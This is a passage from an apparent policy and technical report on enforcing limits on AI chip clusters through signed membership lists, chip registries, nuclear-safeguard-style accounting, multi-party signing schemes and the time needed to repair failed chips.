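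A signer should therefore allow repaired chips back into service, so that owners don't have to choose between scrapping them and hiding them. A repaired chip would prove its identity, confirm that it had no old list or session keys, and stay unassigned until a new permission named it. By then another chip would normally have taken its place in the old group, so the repaired chip could replace the next one that failed. Healthy chips in a swapped tray could return to service the same way.

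If the repairer replaced the processor, the board would come back with a different chip but might keep the same serial number. Records should therefore track the identity in the chip's root of trust. The signer would have to treat the replacement as a new chip, and would still need evidence about the old one.

### A registry with one status for each chip

Keeping these records requires a registry, and earlier proposals describe most of what it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that producers and sellers report every chip transfer and that each chip have a unique identifier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds random audits. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a directory of chip owners that must also record damaged chips and that inspectors check by random sampling.

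For re-pairing, each chip would need exactly one status at any time. The table shows a possible scheme drawn from these proposals and the evidence above. Its last column matters if the signer also sets an allowance (a limit on the total number of chips an operator may have across all its groups).

| Status | Evidence for it | Counts towards the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| In a group | The chip's signed receipt for the current list | Yes |
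| Unassigned | The chip's signed statement that it has erased its old list | Yes |
| Awaiting evidence | The operator's fault report and no reply from the chip | Yes |
| In repair | The repairer's receipt | Yes |
| Sealed | An inspector's record of the chip and the seal | No, while the seal is intact |
| Written off | A manufacturer's receipt, a destruction certificate or a signed report of disablement | No |
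| Missing | A missed deadline | Yes |

The registry would then open an entry for the old chip whenever a replacement is added, and close it only when the old chip is in sealed storage or written off. A fault report would move the chip to "awaiting evidence", where it would still count. According to the eCFR, the US export rule similarly lets exporters supply replacement parts only one for one. They may replenish an authorised stock of spares as owners use it, but not enlarge it. Replacements also may not improve the equipment's performance. Locked groups would need a similar condition, because replacing old chips with faster ones makes a group more powerful without changing its size.

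Registries for ordinary chips often rely on the owner's honesty. *ICtoken* (2024) proposes one that records each chip's owner, production stage and status, and lets owners report malfunctioning chips to keep them out of circulation. Trusting owners makes sense where the main threat is counterfeit parts, because owners want to keep bad chips out. With locked groups, an owner could gain by reporting a working chip as broken, so the registry needs evidence beyond the owner's report.

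The registry would probably be incomplete at first. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The rest belong to Chinese owners, smaller companies and unknown parties. Even a broken unregistered chip matters, because an owner could pass it off as a registered one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census based on chipmakers' records and predicts that the registry would cost little to run.

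It would also need frequent updates, because re-pairing would need one for every change. The draft treaty requires countries to update their registers at least every 90 days, and the example fleet would replace almost 900 chips in that time.

### Lessons from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting records, seals and cameras to check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors start with the last physical count, add recorded arrivals and subtract recorded removals. They call any difference between this total and a new count "material unaccounted for". Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits, so inspectors do not have to remeasure everything at each visit.

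The same arithmetic works for chips. If an operator starts a month with 72,000 chips, receives 300 replacements and writes off 280 old ones, inspectors should find 72,020, including 20 failed chips still awaiting evidence that they are out of use. If inspectors find only 72,015, they can use the registry to identify the five missing chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend a gradual response to ambiguous findings. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or organisation, then use more intrusive methods. In an extreme case, they could demand that the operator switch off its clusters. When IAEA inspectors find something ambiguous, they often repeat the whole physical count, which is slow and expensive. Most of a chip count could be much quicker because working chips can respond remotely, leaving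 inspectors to look for those that don't respond.

Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that nobody can build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones. Counting missing chips towards the operator's allowance would be one such penalty. An honest operator would lose the use of one place in its allowance for each missing chip, and a dishonest operator would not increase its total by hiding chips.

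Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. Much nuclear material is liquid, gas or powder, so measurement errors make small discrepancies normal. Chips are separate, individually identifiable objects, so none should be missing. But inspectors can measure uranium with instruments, while a dead chip gives no signal and can look identical to a working one that is switched off.

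The number of chips is also a problem. The example fleet replaces 3,600 chips a year, so inspecting each one on a separate visit would take 3,600 visits. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications worldwide in 2024, but fewer than 3,600. Inspectors would have to check chips in batches or by random sample.

This is more acceptable for chips than for enriched uranium because a small loss matters less. The Daily Herald reports that Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium could be enough for ten bombs, and that IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. A few hundred missing chips are a tiny fraction of a frontier training cluster, and they become obsolete within years.

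Both systems fail when inspectors lose access. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency withdrew its inspectors, and by September it had received no further accounts of the country's nuclear material (IAEA, 2025). It later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" over material at the damaged sites, meaning that it could no longer track the material from the last verified count (Shafaq News). Iran must file a special report on the location and status of its material after events such as attacks or earthquakes, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

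Chip owners should have the same duty after a fire, flood or attack. Such an event could destroy many chips, and the owner could hide surviving ones by claiming they were destroyed too. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* recommends considering an investigation whenever one owner reports that a large number of chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

### How many retired chips are outstanding

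Each retired chip is outstanding until the signer has evidence that it is out of use. The average number outstanding equals the number retired per day multiplied by the average number of days until that evidence arrives. The example fleet retires 9.9 chips a day, so if returns take 30 days, about 300 chips are outstanding at any time, enough for four groups of 72.

That is an upper bound on the hardware available for misuse. If the fault reports are true, most of these chips don't work, and the working ones still need a valid list or broken locks to form a group. But if returns never arrived, the number of chips would reach 3,600 after a year, enough for 50 groups.

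An operator can keep part of its allowance unused, as a deposit, so that it can replace chips during the delay. Suppose its allowance is 72,340 chips and it installs 72,000, leaving 340 places free. Each replacement takes one of these places, and evidence that the old chip is out of use frees it. The total never exceeds the allowance, because a replacement has to wait if no place is free. The last column of the table shows how many free places would avoid such a wait 99 per cent of the time, rounded up to the nearest ten and assuming that failures are independent.

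| Average delay | Chips outstanding on average | Equivalent groups of 72 | Free places needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 7 days | 69 | 1.0 | 90 |
| 10 days | 99 | 1.4 | 130 |
| 30 days | 296 | 4.1 | 340 |
| 90 days | 888 | 12.3 | 960 |

Swapping whole trays would make the problem worse. With a 30-day delay, almost 1,200 chips could be awaiting evidence, about 890 of them in working order. The operator can avoid most of this backlog by having the healthy chips sign their statements before a technician removes the tray. These chips would then be unassigned, and the operator could use them for the next repairs.

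The deposit works best across a whole fleet. If each retired chip instead counted towards the size limit of its old group, every group would need at least one empty place, which makes at least 1,000 empty places in total. Even then, with a 30-day delay, about 4 per cent of groups would have two or more chips outstanding at any time and would have to wait for a replacement.

A fleet-wide deposit also rewards operators for sending evidence quickly. Cutting the delay from 30 days to seven would free about 250 places, enough for three more groups of 72.

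## Who should sign: chipmakers, national authorities or a treaty body

The signer weighs the evidence that a removed chip is out of use and decides whether to approve the new membership list. This gives it power over every operator whose chips accept its signature, because those operators cannot repair or regroup their clusters without it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models how affected groups could govern deployed AI agents, similarly argues that whoever holds the key for signing hardware licences is the governing authority, whether that is a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives.

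The main candidates to sign re-pairing permissions are the chipmaker, a national authority and a treaty body, which is an organisation that several states set up to run an agreement. No published study appears to compare them for this task, so the table is a rough assessment.

| | Chipmaker | National authority | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can verify | Chip identities, firmware and returned parts | Sites, owners and company records in its own country | Whatever member states let its inspectors see |
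| Whom it answers to | Its shareholders and its home government | Its own government | Its member states |
| What it learns | How its customers group their chips and how often they fail | The layout of every cluster in the country | The layout of clusters in rival states |
| If it refuses to sign | Repairs stop wherever operators use its chips | Repairs stop in one country | Repairs stop everywhere, unless someone else can sign |
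| If someone coerces it | Its home government gains power over foreign operators | Favoured operators get extra chips, or disfavoured ones get none | One bloc of states gains power over the others |

A chipmaker is best placed to check the hardware and a national authority to check the site, but rival states are unlikely to accept either as the only signer. The most practical arrangement is probably for states to agree on limits through a treaty body and for local signers to approve repairs within those limits.

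### Chipmakers

Chipmakers already install each chip's secret keys, keep production records and collect failed hardware under warranty. They also sign the firmware, so Petrie and Aarne expect that using firmware to add rules to existing accelerators would take substantial help from the chip designer. A chipmaker would have some control over re-pairing even if someone else signed the permissions.

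A chipmaker knows much less about its chips after it delivers them. It can test a returned chip, but it has no legal power to search a customer's building for one that never came back. It also has a commercial interest in its decisions. A large customer could press it to approve a doubtful request, and it could protect its own sales by refusing second-hand chips or chips repaired by an independent firm.

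Some of a chipmaker's customers are also its competitors. AWS designs its own accelerators but also rents out NVIDIA's, so if NVIDIA signed changes to locked groups of its chips, it would learn how a rival chip designer arranges its clusters. Google designs the TPUs it uses, so if the chipmaker were the only signer, Google would approve changes to its own locked groups.

### Signed permissions in Intel processors

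Intel has already sold hardware permissions that work much like re-pairing. Its On Demand service activated features that were present but switched off in some Xeon server processors. Intel offered customers either a one-time activation or metered use.

*Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022) describes a processor that stores a key certificate in its internal memory and uses it to authenticate an activation payload, a token that switches on a particular feature. Software can also read out a certificate of the processor's current state. The key certificate, the payload and the state certificate correspond roughly to the trusted key, the permission and the signed receipt in a re-pairing system.

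Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024) explains how server owners used the service. The owner entered a purchase code, the server's serial number and the processor's unique identifier on a website, which generated an activation key for that processor. A key made for a different processor produced an error. Owners with several keys had to install them in the order they acquired them, and each activation took effect only after the owner switched the server off and on again.

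The service also had a procedure for failed processors:

1. Before removing the defective processor, the owner read its identifier.
2. The owner installed the new processor and read its identifier too.
3. On the website, the owner entered the old identifier, selected the features to transfer and entered the new identifier.
4. The website issued a new activation key, which the owner installed on the new processor.
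5. The owner could then upload a report of the processor's state, but this was optional.

This is close to a one-for-one swap in a locked group, and it shows that a supplier can automate the paperwork. But Lenovo's steps don't require the owner to prove that the old processor is broken, and they don't remove the features from it. Intel could tolerate this because a false report would have cost it only the price of a feature. A signer for locked groups would need evidence that the old chip had failed.

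The On Demand service does not appear to have lasted. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documentation from its website. Customers had objected to paying extra for circuits already in the processors they had bought. Ansari, writing in April 2026, repeats a description of On Demand as commercially viable, which now looks too generous. On Demand is still good evidence that the mechanism works, but not that customers will accept it when the seller has the key.

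### Apple's approval of iPhone repairs

Apple is a larger example of a manufacturer approving repairs. Some iPhone parts have identifiers that the phone's software recognises, and a new part may not work fully until Apple's software has accepted it. Manufacturers and critics call this pairing, and Apple (2024) describes it as critical to privacy, security and safety.

Apple's *iPhone Introduction* lists what its Repair Assistant software does after a technician fits a part. It downloads the part's factory calibration values, which improve the performance of components such as displays and cameras. It links fingerprint and face sensors to the Secure Enclave, the protected processor that handles the phone's secrets. It also checks for Activation Lock, an anti-theft feature that ties a device or part to its owner's account.

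The effect of a missing approval depends on the device model. According to Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair*, the camera of an iPhone 18 Pro will not work until the owner finishes the repair or restores the phone. On other models, the owner can keep using the phone, but the new part may perform less well, and a new face or fingerprint sensor will not unlock it.

Repair advocates object that the same checks let Apple control who can repair its products. 404 Media's *Oregon Passes Bill That Would Make iPhones More Repairable Everywhere* calls pairing the most important way Apple has kept its hold on the iPhone repair market. Even moving a screen between two identical iPhone 15s required Apple's proprietary software.

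Oregon restricted parts pairing in March 2024. OPB's *With Kotek’s signature, Oregon now has one of the nation’s strongest* (2024) reports that at least three other states had similar repair laws, but that Oregon's stood out because it covered pairing. Google supported Oregon's bill. Apple opposed it, although it had supported a California repair bill that did not address pairing. According to a summary from the Oregon Legislature, for equipment made and sold in the state after 1 January 2025, manufacturers may not use pairing to stop an owner or independent repairer from installing a working replacement part, even one the manufacturer has not approved.

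A membership list does this, because a working chip from another group cannot use its high-speed links until a signer approves it. Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1596* does not apply to locked groups, since it covers only products that people generally use for personal, family or household purposes. But data-centre operators could make the same complaint, and they have far more money at stake.

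A few weeks after Oregon's governor signed the law, Apple announced that it would support used parts, including used face and fingerprint sensors in future iPhones. Apple had worked on this for two years, so the law may not have been the cause. The change shows that a manufacturer can keep its security checks without insisting on new parts. A signer for locked groups could likewise accept any registered chip that passes the checks, regardless of who sold or repaired it. Operators would have less reason to suspect a commercial motive if a different organisation heard appeals against refusals.

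### Pressure from a chipmaker's home state

A chipmaker has to obey the government of the country where it is based, even when its customers are elsewhere. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a recent use of this power. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Anthropic supplies models, not chips, but a US chipmaker that signed permissions could receive a similar order.

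If such an order lasted the same 19 days, the example fleet of 72,000 chips would have about 190 failed chips waiting for replacements. Missed renewals would do much more damage. If every membership list lasted 30 days and the signer normally renewed each one on its last day, about 63 per cent of the groups would lose their high-speed links before the order ended. A signer's power to coerce therefore depends mainly on how long lists last rather than how many repairs it approves.

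On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post that kill switches and built-in backdoors would be dangerous because hackers and hostile states could exploit them.

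The regulator did not publish technical evidence for its allegation, so the dispute is weak evidence about the H20 itself, but it is better evidence of how China would react to a US company signing membership lists. If NVIDIA signed these lists, it could no longer give the same reassurance, because its chips would openly depend on a remote signature. The signer would have less control than a general backdoor provides, since it could not read the operator's data, but it could refuse repairs and let lists expire. Ansari concludes that the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because concentrating that authority would create a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

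Publishing the design would remove some of the suspicion, but perhaps not all. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Among other remedies, it suggests that two rival blocs each supply a security processor for the same device. The device would lock down if the two processors' outputs differed. In a locked group, both processors would check every permission. Using two processors might raise the added cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. It would protect against a backdoor in one processor, but it would not stop a signer from refusing a legitimate request.

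### National authorities

A national authority can fill many of the gaps in a chipmaker's knowledge. It can send inspectors to a site, demand purchase and maintenance records, confirm that a sale took place and prosecute people who lie. It knows the local operators and their language, and might be able to reach a data centre within hours. Signals that help locate chips remotely would support this work but could not replace it.

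A national authority also has a reason to be lenient. A government that wants its AI companies to lead could accept false failure reports or let chips "go missing" in ways that are hard to tell from real losses. It may approve a favoured company's requests without question while being strict with that company's domestic competitors. Other states would see only that the permissions had valid signatures.

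Governments could also abuse the power to withhold permission. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers chips that need an operating licence from the government of the country where they are used. This would help control smuggling and misuse, but it would also let the government shut down a particular user's chips. A government that controlled re-pairing permissions could similarly block repairs for a foreign-owned cloud provider, or for a newspaper that criticises it and runs its own servers.

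One possible safeguard is to let several states issue the same licence and require only one of their signatures. All of them would then have to agree to disable a chip. This would work well for renewing an existing membership list, because renewal adds no chips to the group. It would be riskier for new lists, because an operator could take a false request to the most lenient state.

When chips cross borders, two governments may each have a reason to sign. If an American company sells chips to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the US government may want to approve changes because of its export rules, while the Emirati authorities can inspect the site. Requiring both signatures would give the US a veto over repairs abroad, but requiring only the local one would force the US to trust a foreign authority's inspections. The chips would also need a secure way to accept a different national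 signer if the owner later moved them to a third country.

### A treaty body

A treaty body could apply the same rules to operators in every member state. It would sell no chips and have no national AI industry to protect. It could also compare reports from different countries and notice, for example, that one authority approves far more replacements per thousand chips than the others.

A treaty body might exist anyway. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that an international system of this kind would eventually need one to agree on a hardware design, oversee production, keep registries and decide which chips count as relevant to AI. If the body also signed permissions, it would already have much of the information it needed to do so.

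#### Neutrality and vetoes

Petrie and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to find or create an institution that all the major powers would trust to inspect AI facilities and enforce rules. They propose the flexHEG device partly as a substitute for such an institution, because everyone could examine the device. If chips checked the size limit themselves, states would likewise have to trust a treaty body with fewer decisions, but they would still argue about who controlled that body.

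In the basic flexHEG arrangement for changing rules, a small set of major states or blocs must all approve each update, so each has a veto. Smaller states could share one vote. The veto protects every voting state from rules designed to hurt it, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant member decide how strict the rules can be. If better training methods made groups of 72 chips dangerous, a single voting state could block a reduction in the maximum group size.

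A veto makes much less sense for repairs, because a state could block the repair of another country's failed clusters to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. The flexHEG proposal deals with a similar danger by letting a smaller number of states, such as a majority, renew existing rules when the states cannot all agree on new ones. The same approach could apply to renewals for locked groups.

Membership could also start with only the states that produce the most advanced chips, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes for a Secure Chips Agreement. Because production takes place entirely within those states, they could require security features such as networking limits and approval by several parties. Technical experts from the member states would revise these features over time. Such an agreement would be easier to negotiate than a worldwide treaty, but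 countries that only buy chips might see it as little different from control by the United States.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption, not technical feasibility, is the main obstacle to hardware governance. That understates the technical gaps in locked groups, since Ansari considers chip-level networking limits speculative. But the paper also gives chipmakers a reason to support a treaty body, because one international standard would be easier to build for than different requirements in each market.

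#### Staff and secrets

Approving every change would be a large job. The world has roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. If 5 per cent of them were replaced each year and each replacement needed its own permission, the signing body would receive a million requests a year, or about 2,700 a day. If each request took 15 minutes to review and each reviewer worked 1,600 hours a year, the reviews alone would occupy about 160 people. They would have to cover nights, weekends and several languages. Software could approve most requests, but staff would still have to investigate the suspicious ones.

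States would want a say in who worked for a treaty body. The IAEA's safeguards agreements allow a state to object to particular inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced ones. A treaty body for AI chips could lose expertise in the same way, or some of its employees might secretly work for their home governments.

Those employees would handle sensitive information that a rival government would pay well for. A permission of the kind described earlier identifies the chips in a group and their site. Over several months, a series of permissions could reveal a new military cluster, a company's preparations for a large training run or an unusually unreliable chip model.

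The treaty body would not need owners' names or site addresses for routine work. A national authority could keep these and send the treaty body only chip identities, list lengths and status changes. The treaty body could still check that no chip was in two groups, and would ask for an address only when it audited a case. This would reduce the harm from a leak, though someone might still identify the largest clusters from patterns in the anonymous records.

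### Inspecting cables instead of signing lists

States could avoid most of these arguments by physically limiting the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very little bandwidth to anything outside. The outside connection would be fast enough for a finished model's text output but too slow for the adjustments that chips exchange during training.

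Sending tokens (short pieces of text) takes far less data than sending adjustments to a large model. If each of the 128 chips produces 10,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, the group sends about 5 megabytes per second. A connection of 10 megabytes per second would be enough. Over the same connection, one full set of adjustments to a model with a trillion parameters would take about 2.3 days.

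Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without needing to see anyone's code, and cameras could watch for changes between visits. In their report, Scher and Thiergart consider this achievable with minor modifications to existing technology.

Repairs would also be simpler. A technician could replace a dead chip without a signature, because the new chip would work once installed. Inspectors would only have to confirm that the group still had 128 chips and no new outside connection. Nobody could remotely disable the group by withholding permission, which would remove the sovereignty objection.

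The method requires much greater physical access. Divided into groups of 128, the example fleet would have 563 boundaries to watch, and one hidden cable could join two groups. Some states would refuse to let foreign inspectors and cameras into their most sensitive data centres. The method would also rule out legitimate uses that need a lot of outside bandwidth. It is probably the better choice for the first years of an agreement, when suitable chips do not exist, and for facilities that mostly run finished models. Locked groups become more attractive where there are too many sites to watch.

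### Requiring several signatures

A chip can also divide the power to sign. Under k-of-n approval, it accepts a permission only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give an algorithm for firmware updates, and the same steps would work for a membership list:

1. The chip calculates a digest of the permission.
2. It looks at each attached signature and skips any that does not come from one of the n authorised signers.
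3. It also skips any further signature from a signer it has already counted, so that one signer cannot provide all k signatures.
4. It checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key.
5. It accepts the permission as soon as it has counted k valid signatures. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the permission.

Suppose the signers are the United States, China, the European Union, a group of smaller states with one shared vote, and the treaty body's staff. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three can approve a permission, so three would have to collude to approve an improper one.

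Blocking a permission also takes three of the five signers, because if only two refuse, the other three can still sign. In general, if k of n signers must approve, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals, which here is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the number of votes for a unilateral veto as n − k, which is one too few.

The table shows how k affects both dangers. It assumes, for illustration, that each signer has an independent 10 per cent chance of joining in an improper approval and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a legitimate request.

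| Rule | Signers who must collude | Signers who can block | Chance of an improper approval | Chance of a wrongful block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

A 3-of-5 rule reduces both risks from 10 per cent with a single signer to less than 1 per cent. But this depends on the signers acting independently, and governments often don't. If the US government and NVIDIA each held one of the five signatures, and the government could direct NVIDIA's, it would need only one more signer to approve or block a permission.

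Powerful states may refuse to join without a veto. If the United States and China had two votes each and the treaty body had one, a 4-of-5 rule would let either country block any permission but not approve one alone. Every approval would need both countries, and their four votes would be enough, so the neutral treaty body would have no influence.

A signer could also approve something in secret. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can show a signature to prove that a party signed an update, but proving that it did not sign would probably take hardware evidence from every device holding its key. The flexHEG proposal suggests keeping each signer's key in a secure processor that adds a serial number to everything it signs. If auditors received permissions 501 and 503 from a national authority, they could then demand to see number 502. The details still need research.

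### Separate signatures or one threshold signature

The algorithm above collects separate signatures and counts them. An alternative is a threshold signature, a single signature that at least k parties must work together to produce. The chip checks it against one public key, as it would if one signer had approved the permission.

In FROST, a well-known method of this type, each signer holds a share of the private key. Blockchain Commons, a group that develops open tools for managing digital keys, describes two ways to create the shares. In the safer one, the signers create them together by exchanging messages, and the full private key never exists anywhere. In the simpler one, a trusted person creates the key and hands out the shares, but could keep a copy of the key.

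To sign, the participants exchange temporary values through a coordinator and then each produce part of the signature. The coordinator combines the parts and never learns the secret shares, but it can block the process by refusing to pass on messages. A treaty using FROST would therefore need more than one possible coordinator to avoid giving a single one an unintended veto.

Threshold signatures save space, but this matters little for locked groups. A FROST signature is 64 bytes even if 100 members of a group of 150 must sign. If three signers and the owner each signed separately with the two algorithms recommended earlier, ECC and ML-DSA-87, a permission for 72 chips would grow from 16 to about 26 kilobytes, which still fits easily in Caliptra's buffer.

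More usefully, the signers can replace lost shares, add members or change the threshold without changing the public key. This would suit chips whose trusted keys are in permanent memory. Blockchain Commons describes the feature as newer than the rest of the system, though working prototypes exist. Chips that collect separate signatures can get much the same benefit if an approved firmware update can change the list of signers.

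FROST also hides which members signed. This protects privacy when the signers are individuals, but it would be a serious drawback here, because if three of five states approved an improper permission, the other two would want to know who was responsible. Because FROST relies on elliptic curves, a permission would still need separate quantum-resistant signatures.

Separate signatures are therefore the better choice between states. Threshold signatures could be useful within one signer's organisation. For example, a national authority could require three of its five directors to take part in each signature, so that a thief could not sign with a single stolen share.

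Either method works only if the signers understand what they are signing. Blockchain Commons found that existing tools showed the message to be signed as a long string of characters with no obvious meaning. Software for re-pairing should instead show each signer which chips would join the group, which would leave and how many the group would then contain.

No one has built a complete system of this kind for AI chips. Ansari reviews proposals to require signatures from several parties before a large training run can start, and compares them to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Ansari finds no prototype and lists four unsolved problems: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signer does not respond, how to choose the signers, and how much delay the approvals would add.

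Slow approval should be less of a problem for re-pairing chips than for training runs, because spare chips can keep a group working while the operator waits. Unresponsive signers are a bigger problem for re-pairing, because requests arrive every day. Choosing the signers is the hardest question, because engineers cannot settle it.

### Treaty limits and local signers

The states could agree on the size limit and let a local signer approve ordinary repairs, so that five governments would not have to approve the replacement of one broken chip. *Resourced Authority* recommends a similar division for hardware licences, in which a slow process sets the terms of a licence and a fast one on the device enforces them.

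Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system, but only a smaller majority for changing a setting within a range that everyone has already approved. No published design applies this to membership lists. It could work as follows:

1. At least four of the five signers approve firmware with a size limit of 72 chips.
2. The treaty body signs a delegation certificate for a national authority. The certificate contains the authority's public key, the chips it is responsible for, the largest number of chips it may replace with one permission and an expiry time three months away.
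3. An operator reports a failed chip to the national authority, which checks the evidence. The chipmaker confirms the identity of the replacement.
4. The national authority and the owner sign the new list and attach the delegation certificate.
5. Each chip checks the treaty body's signature on the certificate, then the two signatures on the list. It compares the new list with its old one and rejects it if too many chips have changed or the total exceeds 72.
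6. The national authority reports the change to the treaty body, which can audit it later.

Different changes would need different signatures:

| Change | Who signs | What the chip can check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing an unchanged list | The national authority or the treaty body | That the list is the same |
| Replacing a few failed chips | The national authority and the owner | How many chips have changed, and the size of the group |
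| Regrouping chips or moving them abroad | The national authority, the treaty body and the owner | The size of the group |
| Raising the size limit | Four of the five signers | The number of valid signatures |

If either the national authority or the treaty body can renew a list, neither can shut down a working group by itself. Regrouping needs the treaty body's signature because it can involve many working chips and no fault report. Most operators would need to regroup only occasionally if they partition their groups among customers instead of re-pairing them for every rental.

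A chip can count the changes to its own list, but it has no information about other groups, so the registry would have to enforce any fleet-wide quota. The example fleet replaces about 300 chips in an average month. A monthly quota of 350 would be enough in more than 99 per cent of months if failures are independent. Under that quota, if the national authority approved only false reports, it could release at most 1,050 working chips before its three-month certificate expired.

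The treaty body could catch smaller violations by sampling. If it audited a random 5 per cent of the fleet's 3,600 replacements each year, it would examine 180 cases. If 100 of the 3,600 reports were false, and inspectors could always recognise a false one, they would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. With only 20 false reports, the chance would be 64 per cent. Auditing 5 per cent of replacements worldwide would mean 50,000 audits a year, so inspectors would have to select whole sites and check many replacements on each visit.

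When an audit finds a false report, the treaty body can decline to renew the national authority's certificate without having to disable any chips. Operators in that country would then need the treaty body's signature for each repair. This would be slower, but honest operators could keep working while the states argued over who should replace the authority.

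## How quickly permissions must arrive and what happens when they do not

A signer seldom has to answer within minutes. Diagnosing a failed chip and fitting a replacement usually takes days, and if the rest of the group keeps working, another day's delay does little harm. Speed matters mainly when a failure stops a whole group and the replacement is already on site. A signer that stops answering is more dangerous than a slow one, because every group's membership list eventually expires and must be renewed.

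### How long repairs already take

Cloud customers already wait days for repairs. According to Google Cloud's *Report faulty host*, a fault report usually takes 10 to 12 minutes to process, and the repair takes 3 to 14 days or sometimes longer. For most of the GPU machines it covers, the customer's work moves to a healthy machine if one is free. On A4X machines, which belong to 72-GPU racks, work on the faulty machine stops until it is repaired. A locked group is in a similar position, because a healthy machine from elsewhere is not on its list. Google Cloud's *Report and repair faulty TPU hosts in All Capacity mode* gives the same repair range for TPUs, but customers can postpone the repair if their job can tolerate the fault. An operator could use that time to wait for a permission.

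Repairs can be delayed for reasons other than missing parts. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) compares repairs of two network cards on the same type of Meta server over ten months. The average repair took 125.5 hours for Meta's own card and 197.9 hours for a supplier's, and the slowest tenth took more than 188 and 289 hours respectively. Technicians replaced the card in only 2.9 and 6.7 per cent of cases, so waiting for deliveries can explain little of the average repair time.

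Automation can greatly shorten the process. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud with about 2,000 accelerators. Between March and August 2025, the average time to return a faulty machine to service fell from 55.5 hours to 5.0. The time to detect the fault fell from 26.8 hours to 0.6, and the time to test the machine before it went back to work fell from 28.8 to 4.5. These figures leave out any wait for a replacement, and in practice the accelerator supplier's service schedule was the main bottleneck. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) gives an even shorter average, 0.3 hours per failed machine, but this includes resets, which need no permission.

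Approval adds delay only if it takes longer than the remaining work. An operator can request permission as soon as it knows which chip will be fitted. For GB200 systems, NVIDIA requires customers to get a return number from its support service and to fit only the replacement part it supplies. NVIDIA could send the new chip's identity to the signer when it ships the part, and the permission might then arrive before the part does. If delivery took three days, a one-day approval would not delay the repair.

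There is less time for approval when a replacement is already in stock, because approval has to come before the final tests of the high-speed links. By SIGMA's best figures, a one-hour wait for approval would extend a five-hour repair to six hours, and a one-day wait would extend it to 29 hours.

### What waiting costs

Little's law, used earlier to calculate the number of outstanding retired chips, also gives the number of requests waiting. With 9.9 failed chips a day in the example fleet, a one-day wait leaves an average of 9.9 requests pending. The lost capacity depends on how many chips each failure puts out of use.

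| Extra wait for approval | Requests pending | Fleet idle if the whole group stops | Fleet idle if one tray of four stops | Fleet idle if only the failed chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.002% | 0.0006% |
| 1 day | 9.9 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 7 days | 69 | 7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

If a group keeps running without its failed chip, the loss is 72 times smaller. If the operator writes off each $3.9 million rack evenly over four years, a one-day wait costs about $9.6 million a year when whole groups stop and about $130,000 a year when they keep running. Even the larger sum is modest compared with the fleet's $3.9 billion cost.

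A seven-day wait with stopped groups would be a serious burden. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on effective training, so a 7 per cent loss would exceed the 3 to 5 per cent that job lost in total. But Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* notes that companies can end up buying 10 to 20 per cent more hardware than they need as a buffer against failures. Operators with that much spare hardware could absorb a one-day wait without buying more.

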